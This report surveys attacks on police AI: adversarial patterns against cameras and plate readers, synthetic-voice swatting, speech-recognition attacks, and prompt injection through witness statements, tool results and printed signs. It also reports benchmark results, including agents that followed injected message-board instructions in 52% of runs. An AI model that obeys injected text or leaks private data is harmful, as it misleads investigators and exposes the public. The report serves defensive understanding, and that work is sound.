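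Attackers have more reason to use a sophisticated attack on baggage scanners than on cameras, because X-rays can reveal a gun that a pocket or bag would hide from a camera. *CRaFT-XDet* (2026), which proposes a new X-ray detector, cites X-Adv, a 2023 attack that used physical objects to mislead such scanners.

### Number plates

Kalidasu and Ganapathy tested whether someone with little money or expertise could defeat a plate reader without breaking the law. They printed a patterned poster and mounted it behind the plate, where it formed a wide border and covered none of the text. They argue that this is legal in Texas, where the law forbids coatings, stickers and lights that interfere with a plate.

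The pattern attacks both steps of plate reading. It lowers the software's confidence about where the plate is and makes it more likely to include the frame in the area it reads. Shapes in the frame that resemble letters then interfere with the real ones. The whole attack cost less than $100, and commercial AI coding assistants wrote all the attack software, but the attackers needed a full copy of the plate reader (an open-source program called fast-alpr) and 300 labelled photographs of their own car.

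The frame cut correct readings by 49% overall and by 60% in full sun. A second version was designed to make the software read a particular false number, and it did so in 14% of images overall and 18% at dusk. That number differed from the real one by only two characters, so incriminating a stranger by making the software read their car's number would be considerably harder.

At night with a camera flash, the attack increased correct readings by 35%, because number plates reflect light straight back to its source and the plate shone while the frame stayed dark. This matters because many roadside readers have their own infrared lights. Kalidasu and Ganapathy did not test infrared, and they chose not to try the frame on commercial readers. They think a reflective frame might make the attack work under flash, which seems plausible but is untested.

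In earlier work, one team reached a 91% impersonation rate by shining spots of light on the licence plate with a device that Texas law forbids. Most other attacks on plate readers required editing the image after the camera had taken it.

The physical tests varied the conditions unevenly:

| Test | Distance | Angle | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaznacheev and colleagues, forehead patch | People walked towards the camera; no rates by distance | Head movements within 15 degrees | Similar rates indoors and in daylight, although the paper's own limitations mention only indoor tests |
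| Borsukiewicz and colleagues, face paint | Two distances | Five head positions | Good, even light only |
| Leonenkova and colleagues, phone screen | No rates by distance | No rates by angle | No rates by lighting |
| Wang and colleagues, clothing | Weaker with distance, in simulation | Worked from most sides | Indoors and outdoors, without separate rates |
| Zhang and colleagues, clothing | Worked across the range without a defence; weaker with distance against most defences | Weakest from the side | No rates by lighting |
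| Kalidasu and Ganapathy, plate frame | 5 to 50 feet | Little effect up to 20 feet to either side | Best in sun; failed under flash |

### Masks, mud and swapped plates

Most offenders use simpler methods. A balaclava or a hood and sunglasses hides the information that face matching needs, whichever model the police use. Borsukiewicz and colleagues concede that covering the face would usually be simpler than their paint and give stronger anonymity. Software can't reliably restore what a mask hides (*AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, 2026).

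Poor footage often undermines facial recognition without any deliberate attack. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) shows pictures from Philadelphia police appeals that are dark, blurred and taken from awkward angles. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) notes that even the best face-matching systems can become much less accurate when there are few pixels between a person's eyes. Someone who keeps their head down and stays far from the camera gets some of the benefit of an adversarial pattern without using one.

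Licence plates are similar. A cover or a smear of mud can stop a plate reader from working. A stolen plate works better than any printed frame, because the camera reads it correctly and reports the wrong car. The frame has only an 18% chance of producing a number that differs from the real one by two characters.

People notice crude methods. An officer can stop a car with a covered plate, and someone wearing a balaclava in summer will attract attention with or without AI. Face paint in bright chevrons is also conspicuous. Camouflage clothing and decorative plate frames probably appeal mainly because they don't draw attention. They would suit someone who needs to pass cameras repeatedly without giving anyone a reason to stop them, such as a person watching a police station. Mud falls somewhere in between, since Kalidasu and Ganapathy point out that it is hard to tell a deliberate pattern of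 dirt from the result of an off-road trip.

The new attacks therefore add little to what a burglar can already do. A police force that expects more patient opponents has reason to ask what its supplier has done to defend against these attacks.

### Training a model on attacks

The best-known way to harden a model is adversarial training, which shows it attacked images while it learns. Ordinary training looks for parameters *θ* that make the average error small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average *worst-case* error small:

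min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

*L* measures how wrong the model's answer is for an image *x* with the correct label *y*. The inner part represents an attacker looking for the change *δ*, no larger than *ε*, that increases *L* the most, and the outer part represents a defender adjusting the model to reduce *L* on the changed image. In practice the trainer alternates between the two. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the trainer approximates it with a gradient attack of perhaps ten steps, which makes training take roughly ten times as much computation.

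Adversarial training is partly effective. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% accuracy in 2024 when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 levels. An ordinary model scores close to zero under the same attack. But one error in four is a lot for a task as easy as telling a frog from a lorry, and the test doesn't include patch attacks.

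Zhang and colleagues tested nine defended detectors, including one with adversarial training against changes of up to 4 levels per pixel. That detector missed the actors in only 5% of frames when they wore clothes designed to fool an undefended detector. When the team designed new clothes to fool the defended one, it missed the actors in 77% of frames.

To test whether an attacker could prepare for every defence at once, the team designed another set of clothes against three detectors together, one undefended and two with different defences. The clothes beat all nine defences, with miss rates from 65% to 98%. Adversarial training did best, at 65%. It also caused no obvious loss of accuracy in this case, since the detector trained this way was slightly better than the ordinary one at finding people in clothes with random patterns.

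Several of the other defences look for the patch and remove it, for example by blanking out areas with unusually busy texture. This makes sense for a sticker, but when the pattern covers a whole outfit, the defence may blank out the person too. Another method limits the unusually strong signals that patches tend to create inside a detector. Against a patch of standard size, it raised one detector's average precision (a score out of 100 for finding people without false alarms) from 37 to at least 53. It gave no benefit against a patch that was one and a half times as wide and designed with the defence in mind.

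Kalidasu and Ganapathy suggest the same method as a likely defence against their plate frame. It may well stop that frame, but Zhang and colleagues' results give little reason to expect it to stop a later one, at least if the attacker knew about the method and had room for a larger pattern.

### What a certificate guarantees

Because defences keep failing against new attacks, some researchers want a mathematical guarantee that no attack of a given size can succeed. Exact methods follow every possible change through each layer of the network, which takes too much time and memory for large models. Randomized smoothing needs less of both and works with almost any model. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer.

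A small change to the original image can only slightly alter the mix of noisy copies, so it can only slightly alter the vote. If the winning answer has a large enough lead, no change within a certain radius can overturn it. That radius is

r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where *σ* is the strength of the noise, *p₁* is a cautious estimate of the winning answer's share, and *p₂* is a cautious estimate of the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With *σ* = 0.25, *p₁* = 0.9 and *p₂* = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32.

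The radius is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. If the change is spread evenly over the 10,000-pixel photograph, a radius of 0.32 allows each pixel to change by 0.0032, which is less than one brightness level. The attack at the start of this section changed each pixel by 0.03, a total distance of 3, so the certificate wouldn't cover it.

A patch is even further outside the certified radius. A sticker that covers 30 by 30 pixels and changes each by 0.5 has a distance of 15, almost fifty times that radius. A disguise can change most of the face. Certificates of this kind also don't cover turning the head or moving the camera, which can change thousands of pixels even though the scene may look much the same to a person. More noise would give a larger radius, but it would also obscure the details that distinguish one face from another.

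Smoothing also requires a lot of computation for live video. With 1,000 noisy copies per frame, a camera running at 25 frames a second would need 25,000 runs of the model every second. The runs can happen in parallel, but this raises the hardware cost.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that certificates may do more for the appearance of security than for security. Their central point is that a certificate guarantees only that small changes to the image would not change the answer, which may already be wrong. An attacked image can therefore receive a certificate, just as a clean one can. They give the example of a classifier that returns the same answer with a 75% share for every input. If that answer were "no weapon", the classifier would be useless, yet every image would receive a certificate, with a radius of about 0.17 for noise of 0.25.

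They also argue that publishing certificates may speed up an attack, because an attacker who can see them learns where not to look. They further object that a guarantee for one way of measuring distance can be very weak for another, which leaves room for an attacker who measures change differently. In their view, an operator can currently draw a reliable conclusion only when a certificate is missing.

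Cullen and colleagues also consider the objections that partial protection is still protection and that researchers are writing for technical readers who understand the limits. They reply that people will take "guaranteed" as a promise, and that an organisation that believes its model is certified may neglect other defences.

The objection holds for a certificate attached to a single live image, where nobody knows the true answer. It is weaker for a test set with known labels, because a tester can count the images that the model classifies correctly and whose certificates exceed a chosen radius. That count gives a lower limit on accuracy against any attack within that radius, including attacks that nobody has invented. Neither use would help much against someone wearing patterned clothes, which change the image far more than the certificates cover.

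### Catching what the model misses

If the model can't be made reliable against a patch, the rest of the system has to limit the damage. An officer who checks each face match can catch false ones, which addresses much of the impersonation problem. This check doesn't help against evasion, because a missed person produces no alert to check.

A second sensor, such as radar, can help when a camera misses an object. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) examines camera detection of uncrewed boats, some of them disguised. A printed pattern on the hull hid the boat from two detectors in 18% and 23% of images when the attacker knew the detector, and from an unfamiliar type of detector in 5% to 8%. Glare and spray raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points. Radar could still detect the boat, and a radar track with no matching camera detection is a reason to investigate.

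Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest a similar comparison between visible and thermal cameras. If a number-plate reader also records a car's make and colour, police can compare them with the registration for its plate. A careful thief can evade this check by stealing plates from a car of the same model and colour, but a driver whose printed frame changes two characters has no control over which car the new number belongs to. The check also catches ordinary misreadings, so a police force could justify it even if nobody attacked its cameras.

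## False calls, synthetic voices and altered sound

An attacker can alter a sound so that software transcribes or classifies it wrongly, much as a printed pattern can mislead a camera system. An attacker can also make a hoax call, reporting a shooting in clear English that the software transcribes accurately even though the report is false. The evidence for altered-sound attacks comes from laboratories, while emergency call centres regularly receive hoax calls.

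### From speech to priority code

Speech-recognition software cuts a call into short slices, turns each slice into a list of numbers and works out the most likely words. A call-taker or another program uses the words to choose an incident type, such as a noise complaint or a shooting. The priority code, which indicates how urgently dispatchers should send help, depends on the incident type and details such as whether anyone has a weapon.

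Altered audio does harm by making the software transcribe a call incorrectly. If the software writes "he has a gun" when the caller said "he has gone", every later step will be wrong, but anyone who listens to the recording can find the error. When a caller falsely reports a shooting, the transcript matches the recording and the priority code is the right one for a shooting, so even an agency with perfect speech recognition would still send armed officers to the address.

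A caller who wants to lie therefore has little use for altered audio. It would mainly help someone who wants the software to receive a different message than the call-taker does, or who wants to interfere with somebody else's call.

### Hoax calls

Swatting means reporting a false threat to life so that armed police go to someone's address. The name comes from SWAT teams, the heavily armed units of American police forces. In an August 2026 notice, the FBI says that callers' targets have shifted from private enemies towards schools, hospitals, places of worship and government buildings, and that callers often target several at once.

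The Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) presents a survey of 766 people in emergency communications, mostly in the United States. Of these, 641 reported at least one swatting incident in the previous year and 68 reported more than ten. Another 60 couldn't give a number. The survey was voluntary, so people whose centres had a swatting problem may have been more likely to answer.

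The survey also recorded 262 instances of AI-generated voices, which call-takers recognised by a robotic tone, flat rhythm or odd phrasing. That method misses any synthetic voice that passes as human, and it may count some real people reading from a script. Fake caller numbers seem to cause more trouble than fake voices, since 549 respondents named them as an obstacle to checking a call.

In March 2026, a caller with an AI-generated voice demanded $10,000 from a police dispatch centre and threatened to set off a bomb. Hoax callers had used synthetic voices before. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 524* describes a seller called Torswats, who offered swatting calls with computer-generated voices on the messaging service Telegram. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Alan W. Filion*, which charges a Californian teenager, lists "Torswats" among his aliases. According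 to the department's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree*, Filion made more than 375 hoax and threat calls in about 17 months and was sentenced to four years in prison.

It is often hard to tell whether a voice was synthetic. On 4 July 2025, someone told 911 that the daughter of a senior Secret Service official was running around the family home with a weapon. The caller seemed to be imitating the official's voice, but Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that investigators were still trying to determine whether the voice was a deepfake.

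A synthetic voice can also mislead the police indirectly, by deceiving someone who then calls them. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1615*, a resident of Boone County, Missouri, received a call in July 2026 that showed their daughter's name and number. A voice like hers said that she had been kidnapped at gunpoint, and a second voice demanded a ransom. Police found her safe in another city. A synthetic-voice detector on the 911 line would not help in such a case, because the person calling the police is a real, frightened parent.

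### Phoenix's automated line

The FBI lists a call to a non-emergency number as a possible sign of swatting, because people using internet phone services may be unable to dial 911 directly. In Phoenix, Arizona, an AI system now answers the non-emergency line. The city's police handled more than 605,000 non-emergency calls in a year, according to Phoenix New Times.

The system, CallTriage, comes from the software company Versaterm. ABC15's *Phoenix 911 dispatchers now use AI to handle non-emergency calls* reports that CallTriage asks callers whether they want to continue in English, then uses yes-or-no questions to find out whether they need a person. It can send them to information on topics such as barking dogs, fireworks, identity theft or jail inmates. Someone reporting a car break-in may receive a text message with a link to an online form. If the incident needs an officer, the system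 passes the call to an operator, who enters it for dispatch. Callers can also ask for a person.

This arrangement limits what an attacker can achieve, because a hoax caller still has to convince the operator. Altered audio could misroute a call, but the system can only choose from a fixed set of destinations and cannot dispatch a police car itself. The more worrying mistake is sending a genuine emergency to a web form.

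*Phoenix Police AI Call Triage Raises Governance Issues* (Sivesind, 2025) reports a cost of $643,000 for the AI call triage system and says that controlled trials and a limited public launch shortened waiting times. Portland, Oregon, had dropped the same product because it performed badly on the city's old hardware, so Phoenix upgraded its phones first. Phoenix planned formal reviews of call volume and satisfaction after 30, 60 and 90 days. The City of Phoenix's *Phoenix PD Honored with National Innovation Award* reports 17% fewer non-emergency calls within two months.

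These figures measure convenience. Neither the city nor Versaterm appears to have published how often the system sends callers to the wrong place, how that rate varies across its 36 languages, or how the system performs when people try to deceive it.

### Altered speech

Early attacks on speech recognition required the attacker to know a speaker's words in advance and line up the alteration with them, which is impossible on a live call. Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026), in *GhostPrefix*, removed that requirement. They designed sounds, typically about a second long, that change the transcript of whatever someone says next. To add a chosen phrase *c* to the start of the transcript, they look for the sound *p* that achieves

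min over p of the average over x of L(f(p ⊕ x), c + f(x))

where *x* is a recording of speech, *p* ⊕ *x* is the same recording with the sound in front, and *f* is the speech recogniser. *L* measures how far the transcript is from the one the attacker wants, which is the chosen phrase followed by the normal transcript. Averaging over many recordings makes the sound reusable. The team also simulated echoes, background noise and different loudspeakers, just as designers of printed patches simulate different viewing angles.

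Another version of the attack replaces the whole transcript. Many recognisers write a transcript piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones, and stop when they produce an end marker. The attack sound makes such a recogniser write the attacker's sentence and then the end marker, so it never transcribes the speaker.

When the team fed the audio directly to the software, adding a phrase worked 97.6% of the time on average across 13 openly available models, and replacing the transcript worked 93.4% of the time across eight models. When the audio was played through a loudspeaker, the two attacks worked 91.5% and 89.5% of the time on average, in tests on no more than three models. In a car traveling at 40 to 50 miles an hour, success fell to between 73% and 83%.

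A third version simply garbles the transcript. The usual measure is the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where *S*, *D* and *I* count the substituted, deleted and inserted words and *N* is the number of words the person actually said. The attack raised it to 1.18 on average. The rate can exceed 1 because the software may add words that nobody said.

In one demonstration, a sound inserted a sentence cancelling next week's meeting into a transcript, and an AI note-taking program repeated the cancellation in its summary. A tool that summarises 911 calls could presumably repeat inserted sentences too.

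This attack would be much harder to use on an emergency call. The attacker needed a full copy of the speech recogniser, and in the indoor tests the loudspeaker was 10 to 20 centimetres from the laptop that recorded the speech. An abuser who could hold a loudspeaker that close to a victim's phone could also take the phone. A hoax caller could play the sound into their own phone, but a traditional phone line removes frequencies above about 3,400 hertz. The team did not test phone calls, and their simulated equipment kept all frequencies up to at least 4,000 hertz.

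The attack also does not necessarily work on other recognisers. During a demonstration against a voice assistant, Zoom's transcription service was also running and recorded only the person's words. Liu and colleagues present this as evidence that the sound is inconspicuous, but it also shows that the sound failed against a system they had not designed it for. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes a different method, whose altered speech carries over between open models, but leaves wider tests on commercial and live-transcription services to future work.

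Protopopov (2026) reports in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* that people can usually hear attacks played through a loudspeaker. Liu and colleagues disguised their attack sounds as car horns and phone notifications. Listeners rated the naturalness of these sounds at 2.4 to 2.9 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.1 for genuine background sounds. A call-taker who hears strange noises all day might still ignore an attack.

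One defence transcribes each recording twice, the second time after a small change such as lowering and restoring its sampling rate. *Catch Me If You Can* (2021) describes one such detector, Waveguard, which flags the recording if the two transcripts differ too much. Ordinary speech should survive the change better than a finely tuned attack. But Liu and colleagues designed their attack sounds to survive many such changes, and steady background noise barely affected them. Short clicks or tones played over the sounds noticeably reduced the attack's success, but an attacker who knew about them could include them in the simulation.

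An agency could also run two unrelated speech recognisers and have a person listen whenever they disagree. Strong accents and bad lines would cause disagreements too, but a person should probably hear those calls anyway.

### Gunshot detectors

Su, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth*, attacked two research systems that identify sounds and mark when each one starts and stops. By adding faint noise to recordings, they made the systems report sounds that weren't there or miss ones that were. The attacks changed the output as intended for 82% of the targeted moments on one system and 92% on the other, with few changes elsewhere. The researchers had full access to both models and edited the recordings digitally.

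Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on a gunshot detector in use by police. The best-known one, ShotSpotter, uses a network of microphones across a city. An attacker's added noise would have to work at several of these microphones, despite different distances and echoes.

SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, says in *From Detection to Conviction* that human reviewers assess every sound the software flags before an alert reaches an officer. The reviewers reversed the software's decision 10% of the time, according to a 2021 company account cited in the Associated Press' *Confidential document reveals key human role in gunshot tech*.

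There is more evidence about accidental errors, but it is disputed. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law journal article, argues that innocent noises routinely trigger false alerts. In *Is the system is easily fooled by other loud noises*, SoundThinking claims 97% accuracy and says that an analytics firm verified the figure. Like the false-alert figure from Croydon, the 97% figure is an average over ordinary use, not a test of deliberate deception. It is also easier for hoax callers to play recorded gunfire to a call-taker over the phone than to fool the detection system.

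### Checking a suspicious call

The simplest check is to call the number back. If the hoaxer has faked the caller ID to show a victim's number, the call reaches the victim, who may be able to say that nothing has happened. If the hoaxer is using a disposable internet number, they can answer and repeat the story. A successful call-back therefore shows that the caller controls the number, but not that they are at the scene.

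Location checks are also limited. A mobile call to 911 normally comes with an estimate of the phone's position, but an internet call may come with only an address that the user typed in, and a call to a non-emergency line may come with no location at all. A mismatch between the caller's location and the reported emergency doesn't prove a hoax, since people sometimes call about a relative in another city.

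Evidence from outside the call is harder to fake. The Public Safety Threat Alliance recommends that call centres arrange contacts at schools and businesses in advance, so call-takers can ask someone in the building what is happening. The FBI notes that a real emergency in a public place usually produces several calls. Counting calls is less useful for a private home, where a genuine victim may be the only witness.

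### What a synthetic-voice detector would add

Suppose 1 call in 1,000 has a synthetic voice, and a detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of real callers. In 100,000 calls, the results would be:

| | Synthetic voice | Real voice |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 |

The chance that a flagged call is synthetic is 95 / (95 + 999), or about 9%. On a line as busy as Phoenix's, the detector would flag about 18 calls a day, and 16 or 17 of them would come from real people. For half the flagged calls to be synthetic, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 real caller in 1,000.

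These rates are invented, and an attacker who can test voices against the detector would lower the 95%. Detecting synthetic voices is also different from detecting hoaxes, because some people who can't speak use a device that speaks for them, and many hoaxers use their own voices.

A flag is more useful when combined with other evidence. Suppose synthetic-voice calls were ten times as likely as real ones to lack a location, and this was unrelated to the detector's errors. A flagged call without a location would then have about a 49% chance of being synthetic. That would justify asking more questions and calling the school, but not ignoring the report. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, advises that it is often safest to send help and tell responders about the doubts, so that officers know before they arrive that the story may be false.

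## Instructions hidden in what a language model reads

If a language model reads the transcript of a call, a hoax caller can try to give the model instructions as well as deceive the person who answers. For example, the caller might tell the model what to write in a summary or which tool to use. This kind of prompt injection requires no special equipment or knowledge of how the model works, only a way to get words into its input.

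### How a witness statement becomes an instruction

In the example of the shooting outside a shop, suppose three witnesses file statements online. Two describe a red pickup. The third, a friend of the driver, adds a line asking any software that summarises the case to call the truck blue throughout. An officer then asks an incident-report assistant for a one-paragraph summary.

The assistant's software assembles a single prompt. The agency's rules come first, including one that tells the model to report what each witness said without changing it. The officer's request comes next, followed by the three statements from the case file. The software splits all of this into tokens. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of an answer *y* with *n* tokens is

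P(y | r, q, d) = P(y₁ | r, q, d) × P(y₂ | r, q, d, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | r, q, d, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where *r* is the rules, *q* is the officer's request and *d* is the statements. All three enter the formula in the same way, as text that comes before the answer, and no term represents authority. Developers do put special markers around each part, and they train models to give priority to text marked as rules. But the markers are tokens too, and the priority is a habit learned from examples. Nothing in the software enforces it.

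Models also learn in training to follow instructions, and the third witness's line looks like one. Whether it changes the summary depends on its wording, its position and the model's training. If the model computes "blue" as the most likely colour and writes it, the word becomes part of the input for the rest of the paragraph, which will then tend to stay consistent with it.

If the friend had simply lied about the colour, an accurate summary would have given two witnesses for red and one for blue, and a detective would have noticed the disagreement. With the injected line, the summary may list all three witnesses for blue, misreporting what the other two said.

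The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In it, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a box meant for something like a surname, and poorly written software pastes it into the command it is building. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the surname, so the database can only look up whatever the attacker types as a name. Current language models have no equivalent separation between instructions and data.

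### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the attacker is the person talking to the model. A caller might try to get an automated phone line to ignore its rules, or an officer might try the same with a typed prompt. In indirect injection, the attacker writes something that the model later processes for somebody else, as the driver's friend did. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it.

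An indirect attacker doesn't need to choose a victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 notes that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. An instruction hidden in a widely shared social media post could reach every police force whose software summarises posts about an incident.

Developers have had more success against direct attacks. In OpenAI's own tests, its model GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports failure rates of 0.01% and 0.21%, respectively. A likely reason for the difference is that a model can learn to put the operator's rules above anything the user types, which helps against direct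 attacks. To resist an indirect attack, it has to use a document without following the instructions hidden in it, yet it should sometimes follow a document's instructions, such as when an officer asks for help with the steps in a procedures manual.

One technique attackers can use in either kind of injection is a false claim of authority. A line in a transcript might be falsely attributed to the shift supervisor or the software's supplier, and the model can't check who wrote it. Anthropic found that its model Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than its Claude Opus 5 does. (Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards.) An agency can avoid relying on the model's judgement by tying permissions to the officer's login, so that text the model reads can't change them.

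An attacker can also reframe a request gradually over several turns. Someone filing a report through a chatbot might ask what an officer would need to know about a neighbour, then ask for an example, then ask the chatbot to check the example against the neighbour's record. Each request differs only slightly from the last, and the chatbot's earlier answers become part of its input, which makes it more likely to comply again.

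Anthropic's tests on election misuse suggest that long conversations are harder for models. Mythos 5.1 declined 99.67% of single harmful requests but responded appropriately in only 90% of the longer conversations, though the two tests used different material. In one conversation, a user kept rewording a request for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model refused every time, but in refusing it described how someone could make such a list.

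An attacker can also tamper with what a tool returns. An agent that looks up a number plate might get back a vehicle record with a free-text notes field, and anyone who can edit that field can put instructions there for the agent to read. The record looks official because it comes from a database, even though people typed in its contents.

OpenAI ran a similar test, giving agents a browsing task on a computer where they could find a message board. Posts on the board encouraged them to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of how often it happens in normal use.

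### Signs and photographs

A model that interprets images can read the words in them, so an attacker can give it an instruction written on a piece of cardboard. *CHAI* (2025) studied this attack on mobile machines controlled by such models. The researchers placed written commands in the scenes captured by the machines' cameras, and confirmed on a robotic vehicle that printed signs could reliably influence its decisions. The attack also worked across languages, weather conditions and viewpoints.

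A sign exploits the model's ability to read, which developers build in deliberately, so it may transfer between models more easily than an adversarial patch, which may fail on a detector it wasn't designed for. A sign also needs no optimisation to be legible from different angles, because ordinary signs are already designed for that.

A bystander's sign can't steer a drone that a person is flying, so for most police drones today the risk is to how the video is described. If a language model writes a running description of the video for officers on the road, a sign could change what they read about the scene. Patrol robots that choose their own route would be more exposed.

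One defence is to stop the model from reading text in images, and another is to require proof that an instruction is authentic. *CHAI* argues that both work only in very restricted settings. A fire service needs the model to read the hazard placard on a burning tanker, and police need it to read street names and shop signs. Legitimate instructions can also come from strangers without a digital signature, as when road workers direct traffic with signs. *CHAI* mentions videos of self-driving cars struggling in this situation.

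*CHAI* concludes that the machine must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings, its physical state and its mission. That is reasonable, but the judgement would come from the same model that the sign is meant to mislead. Fixed limits in the flight software, such as a boundary the drone can't cross, would still hold if the model judged wrongly.

### How often injections work on current models

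The most useful comparison comes from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in which people attack AI models. It built a benchmark with help from British and American government institutes and several AI developers, using contest attacks that had worked on more than one model. The attacks try to make agents leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or make unauthorised payments. Anthropic and OpenAI both published results in September 2026:

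| Model | Chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

The attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and a 0.7% chance with ten. For most models from other companies in Anthropic's comparison, the attack success rate was between 24% and 53% over 15 attempts. The comparison did not include GPT-6 Astra.

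Comparisons between the two companies are only approximate. Anthropic used 1,804 attacks and OpenAI used 1,810. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. Anthropic left out its protections against injection but kept its general misuse filters, which rerouted 23% of runs to an older model. The rerouting made little difference, since attacks succeeded in one of 1,653 runs on the older model and four of 5,471 on Fable 5.1.

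The choice of attacks matters more, because the 1.0% comes from attacks written for other models. Anthropic reports results only for models that the contestants had not targeted, since models usually do worse against attacks tailored to them. This makes the comparison fairer, but someone who set out to attack Fable 5.1 would probably succeed more often.

An attack's success also depends on how the agent does its work. Over 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it called software tools directly. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, showed a much larger gap in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that an attack on it never succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding environment. In a test where it used the screen, the first attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th the attacker's chance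 of at least one success had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. These results give police forces a good reason not to let an agent operate old dispatch software through the screen, even when the software has no direct connection for tools.

Newer models have not always been better at resisting injections. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula points out that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking them, and criticizes Anthropic for disclosing this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. An agency that updates its model therefore needs to repeat its injection tests.

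Some of the attacks in Yusuf and colleagues' *SentryBench* tried to send a police car or issue a public alert, but none of the Gray Swan attacks did. The tool-use result is encouraging for an agency whose agent calls tools directly, but only if the agent uses a model as robust as Fable 5.1.

### Training, marking and filtering

Much of the recent improvement seems to come from training models on attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learned to find weaknesses by playing against other models. OpenAI uses this attacker's attacks to teach new models to ignore malicious instructions while still completing the legitimate task. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests because recent models score almost perfectly on them.

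This is adversarial training, as used on image detectors, except that developers can't set a limit like the largest change per pixel, because an attacker can write anything. The 0.21% failure rate for GPT-6 Astra was measured on attacks from GPT-Red, the same general source as its training, so it may understate how often other kinds of attack succeed.

A developer can also mark untrusted text, for instance by putting tags around it and telling the model that everything between them is data. David C notes that Microsoft found several marking methods that make injection harder. In the witness example, the model might then treat a request between the tags as something a witness wrote, not something the officer wants. But this works only if the model follows that instruction. If the tags are always the same, an attacker can type the closing tag so that whatever follows appears to be outside the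 marked text. Random tags prevent that trick, but a persuasive sentence inside them can still affect the model.

Filters try to remove the injection before the model reads it. An attacker can get past a list of forbidden phrases by rewording the instruction, so a developer can use a second language model to detect suspicious meaning. This second model is usually smaller than the main one to keep costs down. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* explains that an attacker can hide an instruction in a puzzle or a role-play that only the larger model can decode. A filter as capable as the main model would catch more of these attacks but make every request slower and more expensive.

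Filtering out hidden instructions is especially hard in police records because emergency calls and witness statements are full of commands, such as "get on the ground" or "don't tell them I called". A filter that flagged every instruction would flag a large share of genuine calls. If the filter allowed ordinary commands, an attacker could write instructions that resemble them.

Some of Anthropic's products combine a filter that looks for injected instructions in what tools return with a second that blocks dangerous actions the model tries to take. If each filter missed 5% of attacks, only 0.25% would get past both if their mistakes were unrelated, but up to 5% could if the same disguise fooled both. Only the first filter could stop an attack that falsifies a truck's colour in a summary, because the model takes no dangerous action.

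### Permissions and approval

An agency can instead accept that some injections will work and limit what they can do. David C quotes a rule from a social media discussion: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A member of the public can report a crime but can't search number plates or edit the incident log, so under this rule a model that has just read that person's statement couldn't do those things either.

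The rule would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", its author conceded, according to The Record. Much of the appeal of an agent in a control room is that it could respond to a report of a red pickup by searching for it.

Dividing the work between two models can recover part of that usefulness. The first model reads the statement and fills in a form, with no access to tools. The second can search the plate readers but sees only the form. If the colour field allows 12 choices, it can carry at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, which is far too little for a hidden instruction. The first model could still choose the wrong colour, but the second would then only search for the wrong truck. Although experienced officers will ask for an "other remarks" box, the form must not have one, because free text could carry an instruction to the second model.

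Permissions must also limit what an agent can do with an allowed tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on protecting company software, notes that if an agent is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can make it send private data out in a plausible email. Blocking every other route off the network would not prevent this.

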